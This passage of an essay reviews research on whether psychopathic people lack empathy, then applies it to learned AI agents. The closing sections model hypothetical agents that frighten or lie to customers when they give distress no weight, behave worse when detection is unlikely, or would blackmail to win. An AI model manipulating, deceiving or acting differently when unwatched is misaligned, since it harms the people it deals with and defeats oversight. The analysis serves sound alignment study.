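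Most other research with this measure concerned participants' fear of threats to themselves. Verona, Patrick and colleagues describe a series of experiments, beginning with Lykken's, in which psychopathic people consistently had weak skin conductance responses to a cue that a shock or loud noise was coming. This skin conductance result is the better replicated one, while results for heart rate were less consistent. The threatening slides, such as the one of a snarling dog, may have produced no difference because they posed no real danger, unlike the shocks and noises in these experiments.

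### Recognising the emotion

People can hardly react to others' distress if they don't notice it. Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues (2012), in *Not just fear and sadness*, pooled 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found that people with psychopathy were worse at recognising emotions in both faces and voices. The difficulty appeared in children and adolescents as well as adults, and extended beyond fear and sadness, the two emotions that matter most in Blair's theory.

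Individual studies disagree widely. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) describes one in which 78 male offenders named the emotions in faces. Those with the highest PCL-R scores got 50 per cent right, the middle group 60 per cent and the lowest group 71 per cent. In another, 50 prisoners who scored 30 or more did as well as 61 who scored 20 or less. Pooling 13 studies of adults gave a gap of 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.41.

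This gap is about the size of the deficit Song and colleagues found on tests of theory of mind. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* suggests that misreading faces may lead to a lack of remorse, because people fail to grasp what they have done to others. The gap seems too small to have that effect, since someone who is slightly worse at telling fear from surprise will still usually know that a person who screams is upset.

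The cause of a low recognition score may also have little to do with emotion. In one of the studies with a null result, people with stronger psychopathic traits spent less time looking at emotional faces but identified the emotions just as accurately. On a slightly harder test, looking for less time might have led them to make mistakes. Whatever the cause, a recognition score relates to the predicted hurt $D$ in the formula for the joke, not the weight $w$.

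### One's own pain and someone else's

In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners while the men looked at pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. They told the men to imagine this happening to themselves in half of the blocks and to someone else in the other half. The high-psychopathy group was the 37 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Of the others, 40 scored 20 or less and 44 scored in between.

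When the men imagined themselves in pain, the anterior insula and middle cingulate cortex responded more strongly in the psychopathic men than in the low-scoring men. When they imagined someone else in pain, both regions responded more strongly in the low-scoring men. The right amygdala responded in all three groups when the men imagined their own pain, but when they imagined someone else's, its response was weaker in men with higher Factor 1 scores.

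The men saw the same kinds of pictures under both instructions, so a general numbness to pain cannot explain the results. In Meffert's study, psychopathic participants' brain responses to an injured hand came close to normal when the researchers asked them to imagine the other person's experience. Perhaps they did this by imagining the injury happening to themselves. Decety's instructions discouraged this, and the difference from normal responses remained in that study.

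The effects were modest, however. Factor 1 scores correlated at −0.27 with the insula's response to another's pain and at −0.26 with the amygdala's, so these traits accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in each. Many callous men must have responded more strongly than many less callous ones. Decety and colleagues also note that the brain network for pain responds to striking events of all kinds. A weaker response could therefore mean that a stranger's injury caught less of the men's attention.

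Their results on connections between regions are more relevant to Blair's theory, in which the amygdala passes the expected value of an action to the orbitofrontal cortex. When the men imagined another's pain, activity in these two regions tended to rise and fall together in the low-scoring men, whereas in the psychopathic men it tended to fall in one region as it rose in the other. The pattern reversed when they imagined their own pain. This could mean that the psychopathic men failed to use another's pain when assigning value, but the analysis shows only a correlation between the two signals, and the men had no action to evaluate.

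The ventral striatum, a region that responds to expected rewards, was more active in the psychopathic men than in the low-scoring men when they imagined another person's pain. Its activity also correlated with Factor 1 (r = 0.21). Decety and colleagues suggest that such men may find others' distress pleasurable, which in the joke example would mean giving distress a negative weight.

Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region is risky, though, because most regions respond to more than one thing. Suppose the striatum responds in 60 per cent of the situations that people enjoy and 30 per cent of those that merely interest them. If enjoyment and interest seemed equally likely before the scan, a response would raise the probability of enjoyment only from 50 to 67 per cent. Asking the men how they felt, or letting them choose whether to see more such pictures, would have been a useful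 check.

Later studies only partly agree with Decety's. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* used scalp electrodes to record the late positive potential, a brain wave that reflects sustained attention to something important to the viewer. In 100 female students, callousness predicted a smaller wave when they imagined someone else's injury but not when they imagined their own. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* found that psychopathy in imprisoned women had no significant relation to the strength of brain responses to pain, only to how activity in different regions varied together.

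Part of the inconsistency may come from combining traits with opposite effects in one score. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes a study in which people with stronger interpersonal and affective traits responded less to others' pain, while those with stronger antisocial traits responded more. If the two effects were equal in size, someone with high scores on both sets of traits would show an average response.

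Pictures of anonymous hands are also a poor substitute for face-to-face interaction, which Burghart, Goldsack and colleagues (2026) studied in *Empathy, physiological synchrony, and psychopathy*. The bodily signals of more coldhearted participants matched their partner's less closely, a sign of lower physiological synchrony. Self-centred, impulsive participants shared their partner's feelings less. However, none of the psychopathic traits was associated with being less accurate about what the partner felt. This looks like the separation between knowing and sharing a feeling that the emotion paradox requires, although Burghart and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

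Some summaries of such research blur the difference between understanding harm and caring about it. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026), written for the general public, suggests that people whose brains respond less to others' pain "may not fully appreciate the harmful impact of their actions". A weak response is compatible with that, but also with fully appreciating the impact and not minding it.

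### Eighty-nine per cent null

Rasmus Larsen, the philosopher who defended emotional theories of psychopathy against the evidence from moral judgement, is also a sharp critic of the empathy research. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people whom clinicians or researchers had assessed with a version of the Psychopathy Checklist. The studies used empathy questionnaires and similar tools, or tests of emotion recognition. Of the 1,672 results reported, 1,490 (89.11 per cent) were not statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in empathy.

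Small studies can miss a slight deficit here, as they did on tests of theory of mind. Suppose ten studies each compare 43 psychopathic men with 43 others, about the average size in the review, and the true gap is 0.24 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis of faces. About eight of the ten will show no significant difference, but pooling all ten shrinks the margin of error from about 0.43 to about 0.14, which is small enough to detect the gap.

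The same arithmetic shows how many null results to expect for gaps of different sizes:

| True gap, in standard deviations | Expected share of null results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 per cent |
| 0.24 | about 80 per cent |
| 0.5 | about 37 per cent |
| 0.8 | about 4 per cent |

The observed 89 per cent lies between the values in the first two rows. We would expect this result if there were a real but small difference in about two fifths of the tests and none in the rest. The calculation is rough because the studies varied in size and many of the results came from the same people. Still, the count is strong evidence against a large general lack of empathy on these tests, but only weak evidence against a small one.

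Larsen and colleagues had good reason not to pool the results. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's digest of their paper, quotes their explanation that more than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics and over a fifth of all results went unreported. About half of the data for a meta-analysis would have been missing or partly guesswork. Researchers are more likely to leave out a dull result than an exciting one, so pooling the reported results could exaggerate the deficit. The 2025 meta-analysis of faces found no sign of publication bias, but its test has little power with 13 studies and could miss results that researchers left out of published papers.

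The critics' best evidence is a comparison by statistical power. If the true gap were 0.24, studies with 20 people per group should get null results about 89 per cent of the time, and studies with 100 per group about 61 per cent. Larsen and colleagues instead found more null results in high-powered studies (89.29 per cent) than in low-powered ones (81.45 per cent). Low power cannot produce that pattern. The most likely explanation is that researchers with small samples tried several analyses and reported those that gave significant results, so some of the published deficits are probably false.

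This comparison was exploratory, and poor tests can produce null results in samples of any size. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the empathy tools have unknown validity and mention recent doubts about the Eyes test. They also point out that the PCL-R includes a rating of callousness and lack of empathy, so a trained rater has usually judged men with high scores to be unempathetic. If these men then do as well as others on an empathy test, either the rater was wrong or the test does not measure what the rater saw. Larsen and colleagues favour the first explanation. But a man who understands his victims' feelings and ignores them would also seem callous to a rater and pass a test of emotion recognition.

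The review is also less relevant to bodily responses than its title suggests, because it covered questionnaires and recognition tests, not skin conductance or brain activity. Blair's study of 36 prisoners and Decety's of 121 may be misleading for other reasons, but the 89 per cent figure does not show that they are.

### Null results in brain imaging

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 brain-scan studies of regions along the inner surface of the frontal lobes. These regions include the front part of the cingulate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Blair's theory places the comparison of values. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4 per cent found no relation to psychopathy. The significant results were also scattered. Of 14 peaks of reduced activity reported in the ventromedial region, only four lay mostly inside it.

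Griffiths, Jarkko Jalava and Larsen worked on both this review and the one on empathy, so the two reviews are not independent. But Deming and another co-author, Michael Koenigs, had published a meta-analysis in 2020 that found altered activity in two of these regions. They now had reason to doubt that conclusion, which rested only on studies that analysed the whole brain.

Comparing studies by statistical power favours a real effect on activity in the ventromedial region. In the smallest studies, 93.6 per cent of tests were null, against 81.7 per cent in the largest. One deception study with 16 participants contributed 50 of the 203 tests from the smallest studies, all of them null. Without it, the null share in the smallest studies would still be about 92 per cent. Across all 455 tests of activity in the region, 34 found less activity with more psychopathy and 15 found more, whereas chance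 alone would produce about 11 of each at the usual threshold.

The direction of the cingulate response is harder to interpret. In tasks that asked participants to work out or imagine what someone felt, 44.4 per cent of studies found a weaker response with higher total psychopathy, and the same share found a stronger one. Some of this disagreement may not be noise. Decety's study supplied one result of each kind, because the psychopathic men responded more strongly to their own imagined pain and less strongly to another's. Counting results by brain region cannot distinguish a pattern like this from contradictory findings.

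Reviews of brain structure in psychopathy have underreported null results. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared 38 original studies with 45 reviews that discussed them. In the original studies, 64.10 per cent of 791 results were null, compared with 8.99 per cent of 1,001 in the reviews. For the amygdala, six of 13 results were null in the original studies and three of 116 in the reviews. Reviews with systematic searches did no better than the rest. Jalava and colleagues scored a region as null if a paper's introduction named it and the results never mentioned it. A different counting method would change the exact percentages, but no reasonable one would close the gap.

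In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen suggests that scientists may have made the evidence look better than it is, partly because exciting results advance careers. He concludes that no reliable evidence links psychopathy, as the checklist measures it, to brain abnormalities of any kind. In a separate introduction to the book, Larsen (2025) goes further, writing that research has never corroborated the common claims about psychopaths, including that they lack empathy. His conclusion about the brain was defensible when most studies had a few dozen participants, but his broader claim overlooks the small deficits that meta-analyses have found.

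A larger study has since complicated both sides of the argument about brain structure, though it suggests that psychopathy has some relation to it. Radecki and colleagues measured the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 804 imprisoned men. Those with higher Factor 1 scores had a larger surface area in 103 of 360 regions, and surface area predicted about 8 per cent of the variation in these scores among men whose data the researchers had set aside for testing. The difference between men with high and low total scores remained after the researchers accounted for substance use, which Larsen names as a possible cause of such findings.

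This relation was unexpected, because a previous meta-analysis of 519 people had found less grey matter in psychopathic men. The volume of a piece of cortex is roughly its area times its thickness, and the two groups did not differ in thickness, so a larger area should mean more grey matter. Either the prisoners differ from the earlier samples in some important way, or much of the earlier work was misleading.

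Radecki and colleagues found no relation between cortical structure and the men's self-reported empathy. Men with higher Factor 1 psychopathy scores did report less concern for unfortunate people, as did the high-psychopathy group after adjusting for self-reported perspective-taking. Low power is not a worry with 804 participants, but prisoners describing their own empathy may have poor insight or want to make a good impression.

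Questionnaires also agree partly because they ask similar questions. In the survey of 300 adults that Petrova describes, three empathy scores together accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in callousness but only 8 per cent of the variation in antisocial traits. A person who agrees that other people's problems don't bother him has already largely answered the empathy questions. Reports from daily life should have less of this problem, since researchers can ask people several times a day about what is happening at that moment. *Ecological Momentary Assessments as a New Approach to Understand Differential Socio-Affective Features*, a commentary on one such study of psychopathy, reports that most of the study's findings were null.

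### What remains of the claim

The least dramatic part of the claim has the best support. People with psychopathic traits are probably a little worse at recognising emotions, though the difficulty is not specific to distress and selective reporting may have exaggerated it. There is also good evidence that those with strong interpersonal and affective traits describe themselves as less concerned about others. Their descriptions could be wrong, but people have little obvious reason to pretend to be callous.

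The evidence that the bodies and brains of people with psychopathic traits respond less to another's distress is weaker. Blair's skin conductance result comes from 36 men. The contrast between responses to one's own pain and to someone else's has better support, because it appeared in Decety's male prisoners and, with a different measure, in female students. However, the study of imprisoned women did not find weaker responses. A large study with one planned analysis, measuring responses to both kinds of pain in the same people, would be more useful than another count of old results.

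This research does not support the claim that psychopathic people have no response to distress, or that a scan could identify someone who lacks one. It also does not establish how much weight psychopathic people give another person's pain when they make decisions, because the participants looked at pictures, named expressions or described themselves, and nothing they did affected anyone's pain.

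## Evidence from brain injury, development and treatment

Research on brain injury, child development and offender treatment can draw on records of how people behaved towards others in real life, sometimes over decades, which brain scans of volunteers do not provide. But people are not randomly assigned brain injuries or parents, and most treatment studies did not assign treatment randomly either, so other explanations are always possible.

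### Knowing the right choice and not making it

A man known to researchers as EVR was a successful professional until a tumour damaged the front of his brain above the eyes. He then made one bad decision after another. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported that he still knew what sensible people do and could give good answers in laboratory tests of this knowledge, but did not act on it in his own life. People taking such tests have to say, for example, what two people could do if they want to watch different television channels, or what might happen if someone keeps money he received by mistake.

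*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes how patients with similar damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex played a card game. In the standard version, players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay \$100 a card, but occasional losses total \$1,250 for every ten cards, leaving a net loss of \$250. The other two pay only \$50 a card, but losses total \$250 for every ten, leaving a net gain of \$250. Healthy players learn to prefer the low-paying decks, and their skin conductance starts to rise before they take a card from a high-paying deck. The patients kept drawing from the high-paying decks and showed no such rise.

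Damasio's group thinks that past outcomes leave feelings that mark an option as bad before a person chooses it. Without this aversive value signal, the patient can state the facts but is not guided by them. That sounds much like Cleckley's emotion paradox. However, neurologists at the University of Iowa studied more than 25 people injured in this region as adults and found that they generally did not steal or attack anyone, and that the harm they did was mostly to themselves. The card game fits this, since the only losses in it are the player's own.

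EVR's case also doesn't prove that knowledge of other people survives such an injury intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested how well people interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. Twenty patients with ventromedial damage did worse than 23 healthy volunteers, while nine patients with damage higher up and further to the side did not. A patient might know that guests dislike insults but miss the look on an insulted guest's face, in which case his mistakes would come partly from poor predictions.

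### The same injury in infancy

In 1999 the Iowa neurologists described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one of them, a 20-year-old woman, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole, lied constantly, attacked people and neglected her baby's needs. The other, a 23-year-old man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. He ran up debts, stole and sometimes assaulted people. Neither expressed guilt. Both had normal intelligence, stable middle-class homes, and brothers or sisters who behaved normally.

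Both played the card game as badly as patients injured in adulthood, with no warning response on the skin. But they also did badly on the questions about social situations. When they discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds.

The neurologists suggested that the two had never acquired the knowledge that people injured as adults retain. Perhaps people need the signal more while learning what to value than they do afterwards. The standard learning rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a child has learned from victims' distress to give hitting a value of −5, and an injury then removes the signal, so that every later blow registers as 0. At a learning rate of 0.2, ten blows would raise the value to about −0.5. But the value changes only when the person hits someone, so an adult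 who already avoids hitting would keep the old value. A child injured before learning anything about hitting would start at 0 and stay there.

Two patients are very little evidence for this. Their injuries differed, and doctors are more likely to hear about an early injury if the child later has serious problems. Someone injured in infancy also lives with the injury for longer. Years of losing friends and living in residential institutions could have stunted the woman's moral reasoning even if the injury itself did not.

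The two also differed from typical psychopathic offenders. Their aggression was impulsive, and their attempts to hide what they had done were childishly transparent. Psychopathic prisoners can usually tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so their moral knowledge looks more like that of people injured as adults. However, the tests differ, and sorting acts is easier than giving mature reasons. Neither kind of injury reproduces psychopathy, which seems to combine fairly normal moral knowledge with a long history of harming others.

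### Damage to the amygdala

A learned restraint can survive a brain injury only if the brain stores it outside the damaged area. In Blair's theory, the mere idea of hitting activates the amygdala, so an adult who loses the amygdala should lose the restraint too. The evidence only partly fits this theory. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists weaknesses shared by psychopathic people and patients with amygdala damage, including weaker bodily reactions to threats and trouble recognising fear in others. But it also notes that amygdala damage in adulthood is not associated with heightened aggression.

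A woman known as SM lost both amygdalae to a rare disease and became almost fearless. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that she gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger although she was poor, and walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that neither of a pair of twin sisters with the same disease met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder.

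Scheffer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 21 patients who had damage to one amygdala, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose whether to write about the feelings or the appearance of a child in a photograph. The amygdala patients chose feelings 43 per cent of the time, the other patients 39 per cent and the healthy participants 52 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly on this task or on a second one, in which participants chose between imagining someone else's reaction to a picture and noticing their own.

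The healthy participants and the patients with other injuries found it more unpleasant to share the child's feelings than to describe the child's appearance, whereas the amygdala patients found both about equally unpleasant. Many of the children looked sad or afraid, so this is close to what Blair's theory predicts, which is that other people's distress should bother these patients less. But this difference did not make the amygdala patients less willing to attend to the children's distress. SM's kindness also suggests that people can help others for reasons other than finding their distress unpleasant.

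The experiment has several weaknesses. Each patient still had one working amygdala, and the samples were too small to detect anything but a fairly large difference. Scheffer and colleagues also excluded people with a history of psychiatric disorder or substance abuse, which could have removed any patients whose injuries had made them antisocial. Willingness to write about a sad child also doesn't show that someone would be reluctant to make a child sad.

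Other patients, described in the review *The Amygdala and Politics*, had damage to one part of both amygdalae and were less generous than healthy people. Stone, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Acquired theory of mind impairments in individuals with bilateral amygdala lesions*, linked such damage to difficulty inferring other people's mental states, which is roughly the reverse of the traditional picture of psychopathy. The small number of patients also makes it hard to establish causes. *The Role of Amygdala in Self-Conscious Emotions*, a report on one patient, notes that the damage extended into the neighbouring hippocampus and that nobody had tested the patient beforehand.

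The age at injury may also matter. SM's damage came early in life, and she cannot recognise fear in faces, while people injured later usually can. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* mentions a suggestion that the amygdala is necessary for acquiring knowledge about negative emotions but not for retrieving it later. If so, part of Blair's theory could still hold, since adults who lost the amygdala would keep what they had already learned. But SM's case counts against this defence, because early damage did not make her callous. Perhaps she had learned to care before the damage was complete, or perhaps caring depends less on the amygdala than Blair thought.

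### Parents, punishment and genes

Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) report in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* that children with both callous-unemotional traits and conduct problems respond less to punishment than other children with conduct problems, as would be expected if psychopathic people have trouble learning from punishment. They do respond to warmth and rewards. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes an older finding that parenting quality had little relation to how badly children with callous-unemotional traits behaved, although maltreatment went with worse behaviour among other children.

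Parenting seems to be related to callous traits in children. In the research that Chinchilla and colleagues review, children whose parents were more involved, used more praise and were less harsh had lower levels of these traits years later. Harshness may make children callous, but callous children may also provoke harsher parenting, or parents may pass on genes for both harshness and callousness. Shared genes can't explain the link in adoptive families, and some studies have found that an adoptive mother's parenting protected children whose genes put them at risk.

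Steven Byrnes, who argues that psychopathic people have unusual drives rather than a defect, doubts that punishment teaches anyone to care, based on twin and adoption studies. Parents reward and punish their children for years, yet growing up in the same home hardly makes adults more alike. Suppose the correlation in callousness is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives the share of variation due to genes, 60 per cent. Genes then explain all of the resemblance between identical twins, and their shared home explains none of it. The remaining 40 per cent of the variation comes from experiences that differ between the twins and from measurement error.

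*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* gives estimates from 43 to 71 per cent for the share of the variation in callous-unemotional traits that is genetic. Chinchilla and colleagues note that most heritability studies of psychopathy find no effect of the home that siblings share.

These twin studies are good evidence against the idea that some people become psychopathic because their parents punished them too little. But they explain only differences between people. If nearly every parent scolds a child for hitting, scolding can't explain why some children are more callous than others, even if no child would learn to care without it. Likewise, a twin study in a country where every child goes to school could find no effect of schooling on reading.

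The twin results also fit Blair's theory about as well as they fit Byrnes's. A child who inherits a weak response to others' distress would learn little from seeing it, and the resulting callousness would count as genetic. Differences between homes would matter little, because children see playmates cry whatever home they grow up in.

Trials of parent training can test whether changes in parenting affect children's psychopathic traits. In one trial, a programme to improve the parent-child relationship reduced these traits more than a control condition in which parents could seek support elsewhere. An adapted form of parent-child interaction therapy also reduced callous traits in children aged about four and a half, and researchers have replicated this in other samples. In the first trial, however, parents rated their own children, and parents who have put effort into a programme may see improvements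 that a stranger would not.

### A programme that may have made offenders worse

In the 1960s a secure hospital at Penetanguishene, Ontario, set up a therapeutic community where patients were supposed to learn empathy and responsibility from one another. In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) followed up 176 men who had spent at least two years there. They compared these men with untreated offenders matched for age, criminal history and the offence that had brought them in, most of whom had gone to prison. The follow-up lasted more than ten years on average.

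| Group | Any new offence, treated | Any new offence, untreated | Violent offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 87 per cent | 90 per cent | 77 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Not psychopathic | 44 per cent | 58 per cent | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |

Treatment was associated with more violence among the psychopathic offenders and less among the others. Rice and colleagues speculated that the programme had taught psychopathic men social skills they then used for "the manipulation and exploitation of others". If so, in the formula for the joke, therapy would have improved their prediction of the hurt, $D$, without raising the weight they gave it, $w$. A man who gives other people's hurt no weight can still use a better prediction of it, for example to choose a more frightening threat.

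The claim that some therapies only made psychopaths "more effective manipulators" spread widely, reaching early writing on AI safety through *Notes on Psychopathy*.

The evidence for it is thin. Only 46 of the treated men were psychopathic, so the gap of 22 percentage points amounts to about ten men. The margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be very small. The study also measured reoffending rather than social skill. We might expect someone who had become a better manipulator to commit more fraud or get caught less often, but the overall rate of reoffending hardly differed between treated and untreated psychopathic men.

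The programme was also bizarre. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes how patients were not allowed to leave the programme and spent up to two weeks naked together in a sealed room, fed through tubes in the wall. They received LSD and other drugs and ran most of the therapy themselves, with little professional supervision. Larsen's *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* adds that in 2017 a Canadian judge compared the treatment to torture. One former patient, who committed more violent crimes after his release in 1976, recalled leaving with an anger he could not control.

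Anger alone doesn't explain why the other patients did better than untreated men. But staff sent psychopathic patients to a disciplinary programme and put them in seclusion more often than they did the other patients, and men who had been through this were more likely to reoffend. The punishment may have made them worse, or staff may have punished the most violent men most, and matching on age and criminal record can't show which explanation is right.

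Two later studies seem to support the manipulation theory, but only weakly. In seven English prisons, 86 per cent of treated offenders with high Factor 1 scores were reconvicted within two years, against 59 per cent of untreated ones. But the pattern was similar for educational and vocational courses, and Skeem and colleagues doubt that these taught anyone to exploit people. In a study of 283 sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario, those with high psychopathy scores who behaved well in therapy were over five times as likely to commit another serious offence as the rest. Some of them may have been able to fool a therapist, but the study had no untreated group, so it can't show that they learned this in therapy.

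### Treatments with better results

Larsen argues that there is virtually no concrete evidence that treatment makes psychopathic people worse. That is slightly too strong, because the Penetanguishene result is evidence, though not good evidence. He has a stronger case against the belief that psychopathic people can't be treated. He cites a 2019 study by Sewall and Olver of 302 men, in which psychopathic men benefited as much from treatment as others did, as measured by sexually violent reoffending.

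Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients outside the prison system, of whom 72 were psychopathic and another 195 possibly so. Psychopathic patients who received enough outpatient treatment seemed to become less violent, as other patients did. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients who got more treatment and those who got less, but people who keep their appointments may also differ in ways that were not recorded. A study of adolescent sex offenders with high psychopathy scores has the same problem. Of those who completed treatment, 30 per cent committed another violent offence, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not complete it. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the adolescents who finished treatment and those who dropped out.

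The programme most relevant to theories of punishment treats imprisoned youths at the Mendota Mental Health Institute in Wisconsin. Each day, staff rewarded the youths for how well they had behaved the day before. Chinchilla and colleagues report that youths with strong psychopathic traits who spent more of their sentence there were less likely to reoffend violently than those who spent most of it in ordinary youth prisons. The youths also described themselves as less psychopathic afterwards. But apart from replications at Mendota, nobody seems to have tested the approach elsewhere. The programme also included intensive treatment, so the rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

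If the rewards did reduce violence, they may have done it without making the youths care more about anyone. A boy who gives no weight to others' pain still has reason to stop hitting people when each peaceful day earns him points. The points stop when he leaves, so a drop in violence that lasts beyond then must have another cause, but that cause could be habit or a better understanding of his own interests. To find out whether he had come to care, researchers would have to observe how he treats someone who can do nothing for him when he thinks nobody is recording his behavior.

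## The argument from psychopathy to learned agents

A program that learns from rewards can behave well without giving anyone's distress any weight, much as the boys at Mendota may have stopped hitting people just to earn points. But anyone who reads the program's reward function can check whether people's distress is part of it. A chess program's reward function leaves distress out, which does no harm. The worry is about more capable programs that deal with people and predict their reactions accurately, but whose reward functions give no weight to people's distress. Journalists and researchers often compare such programs to psychopaths.

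### The agent's score for an action

Suppose an agent scores each action with the formula

$$U = R - wH$$

where $R$ is the agent's own gain, $H$ is the distress it predicts for other people, and $w$ is the weight it gives that distress. This is the formula for the joke in more general letters.

A program that sells insurance by telephone could frighten a customer into buying, which would gain it 10 and cause a distress of 8, or explain the policy calmly, which would gain it 7 and cause a distress of 1. With $w = 0$ it frightens the customer, and with $w = 1$ it explains the policy. The two actions score the same when $10 - 8w = 7 - w$, so the choice switches at $w = 3/7$, or about 0.43.

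Some agents might count distress only when someone catches them causing it. If the chance of detection is $p$, such an agent's average penalty for causing distress is $p \times w \times H$.

| Agent | Frighten the customer | Explain calmly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives distress no weight ($w = 0$) | 10 | 7 | Frighten |
| Gives distress full weight ($w = 1$) | 2 | 6 | Explain |
| Minds only detection ($w = 1$), always watched | 2 | 6 | Explain |
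| Minds only detection ($w = 1$), 0.2 chance of detection | 8.4 | 6.8 | Frighten |

When the chance of detection is 0.2, the agent in the last row makes the same choices as one that always gives distress a weight of 0.2. Its owners could restrain it by making the penalty for each unit of distress five times as large. But if the agent then lowered the chance of detection to 0.01, the penalty would have to be about 43 times the original.

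Better prediction doesn't change $w$, but it helps a program that already gives distress some weight. If the program with $w = 1$ wrongly predicted that frightening the customer would cause a distress of only 2, it would score that action at 8 and choose it. Correcting the estimate would stop it. For a program with $w = 0$, better prediction only opens up new ways to gain. Suppose it could also claim that the customer's daughter had asked it to call. The lie gains 12 if the customer believes it and nothing otherwise, and causes a distress of 9 either way. A program that understands customers poorly might succeed half the time, for an average gain of 6, so it would frighten the customer instead. If it understands them well enough to succeed nine times in ten, the average gain is 10.8 and it lies. With $w = 1$, the lie would score only 1.8, and the program would still explain the policy calmly.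 Rice and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened to the psychopathic patients at Penetanguishene, though their evidence was weak.

The argument from psychopathy to learned agents can be put in four steps:

1. An agent will tend to learn to predict human distress if the predictions help it gain something.
2. Learning to predict distress does not by itself give the distress any weight.
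3. If nothing else in the agent's training gives distress weight, the agent will cause it whenever doing so pays even slightly more than the alternatives.
4. More capable agents will find more such opportunities.

The second step uses people with psychopathic traits as examples of predicting distress without giving it weight. They are weak examples, because they seem to predict others' feelings slightly worse than average, and most tests of their empathy have found no difference from other people. But the second step doesn't depend on them, because the insurance program already shows that prediction without weight is possible. The main dispute is over the third step and what else in an agent's training might lead it to give distress weight. Research on psychopathy could help there if it showed how people come to lack this weight and how to restore it, provided that programs and people are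 alike in the relevant ways.

### How much of psychopathy carries over

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines the comparison between AIs and psychopaths, which newspapers have often made without explaining. Nerantzi argues that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and that both are good at finding means to their ends. An agent whose only goal is to win at chess would blackmail its opponent if that were the best way to win. Nerantzi does not take the comparison literally, since programs are not human and there is too little evidence that they are conscious or can feel pain.

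The missing emotions have different causes. A psychopathic person has feelings and could in principle feel guilt, whereas a program that feels nothing could not. This difference has little effect on the argument, because $w$ describes how predicted distress affects a choice, and a program without feelings can have any value of $w$. The insurance program with $w = 1$ treats the customer decently whether or not it feels anything. The difference matters more for adapting treatments from psychology. Training a psychopathic man to look at other people's faces might revive a response he already has, but a program may have no such response.

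Nerantzi also limits the comparison to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive or antisocial, and who may do well in business. They score high on Factor 1 of the PCL-R and only mildly high on Factor 2. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the prisoners in the research on punishment and moral judgement. Nerantzi's evidence that psychopaths are amoral also includes Blair's 1995 study of moral and conventional rules, whose results later researchers mostly failed to reproduce. The psychopath left in the comparison is close to an idealised figure. Nerantzi notes that writers have compared both psychopaths and AI agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory. *Homo economicus* may be the better analogy, since he is defined by theory and the comparison wouldn't depend on findings about real people.

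The comparison is more useful as a warning about manipulation. Some customer-service programs can detect anger in a person's writing and reply soothingly. Nerantzi argues that agents that can imitate empathy without sharing anyone's feelings are more likely to manipulate people, especially if they are good at planning. In the formula, such an agent uses its prediction of distress to increase $R$ while ignoring $wH$.

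Another philosophical question is whether an agent with $w = 0$ is to blame for what it does. Nerantzi cites T. M. Scanlon's view that a person who can't see why injuring me should count against an action "still holds that this doesn't count against it". On this view, giving someone's pain no weight amounts to taking a position, and a psychopathic person can be responsible for that position. It's harder to say this of a program whose weight is zero only because its engineers left out a term. Most of the writers Nerantzi reviews deny that current AI agents are morally responsible at all.

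### Forcing an agent to consider others

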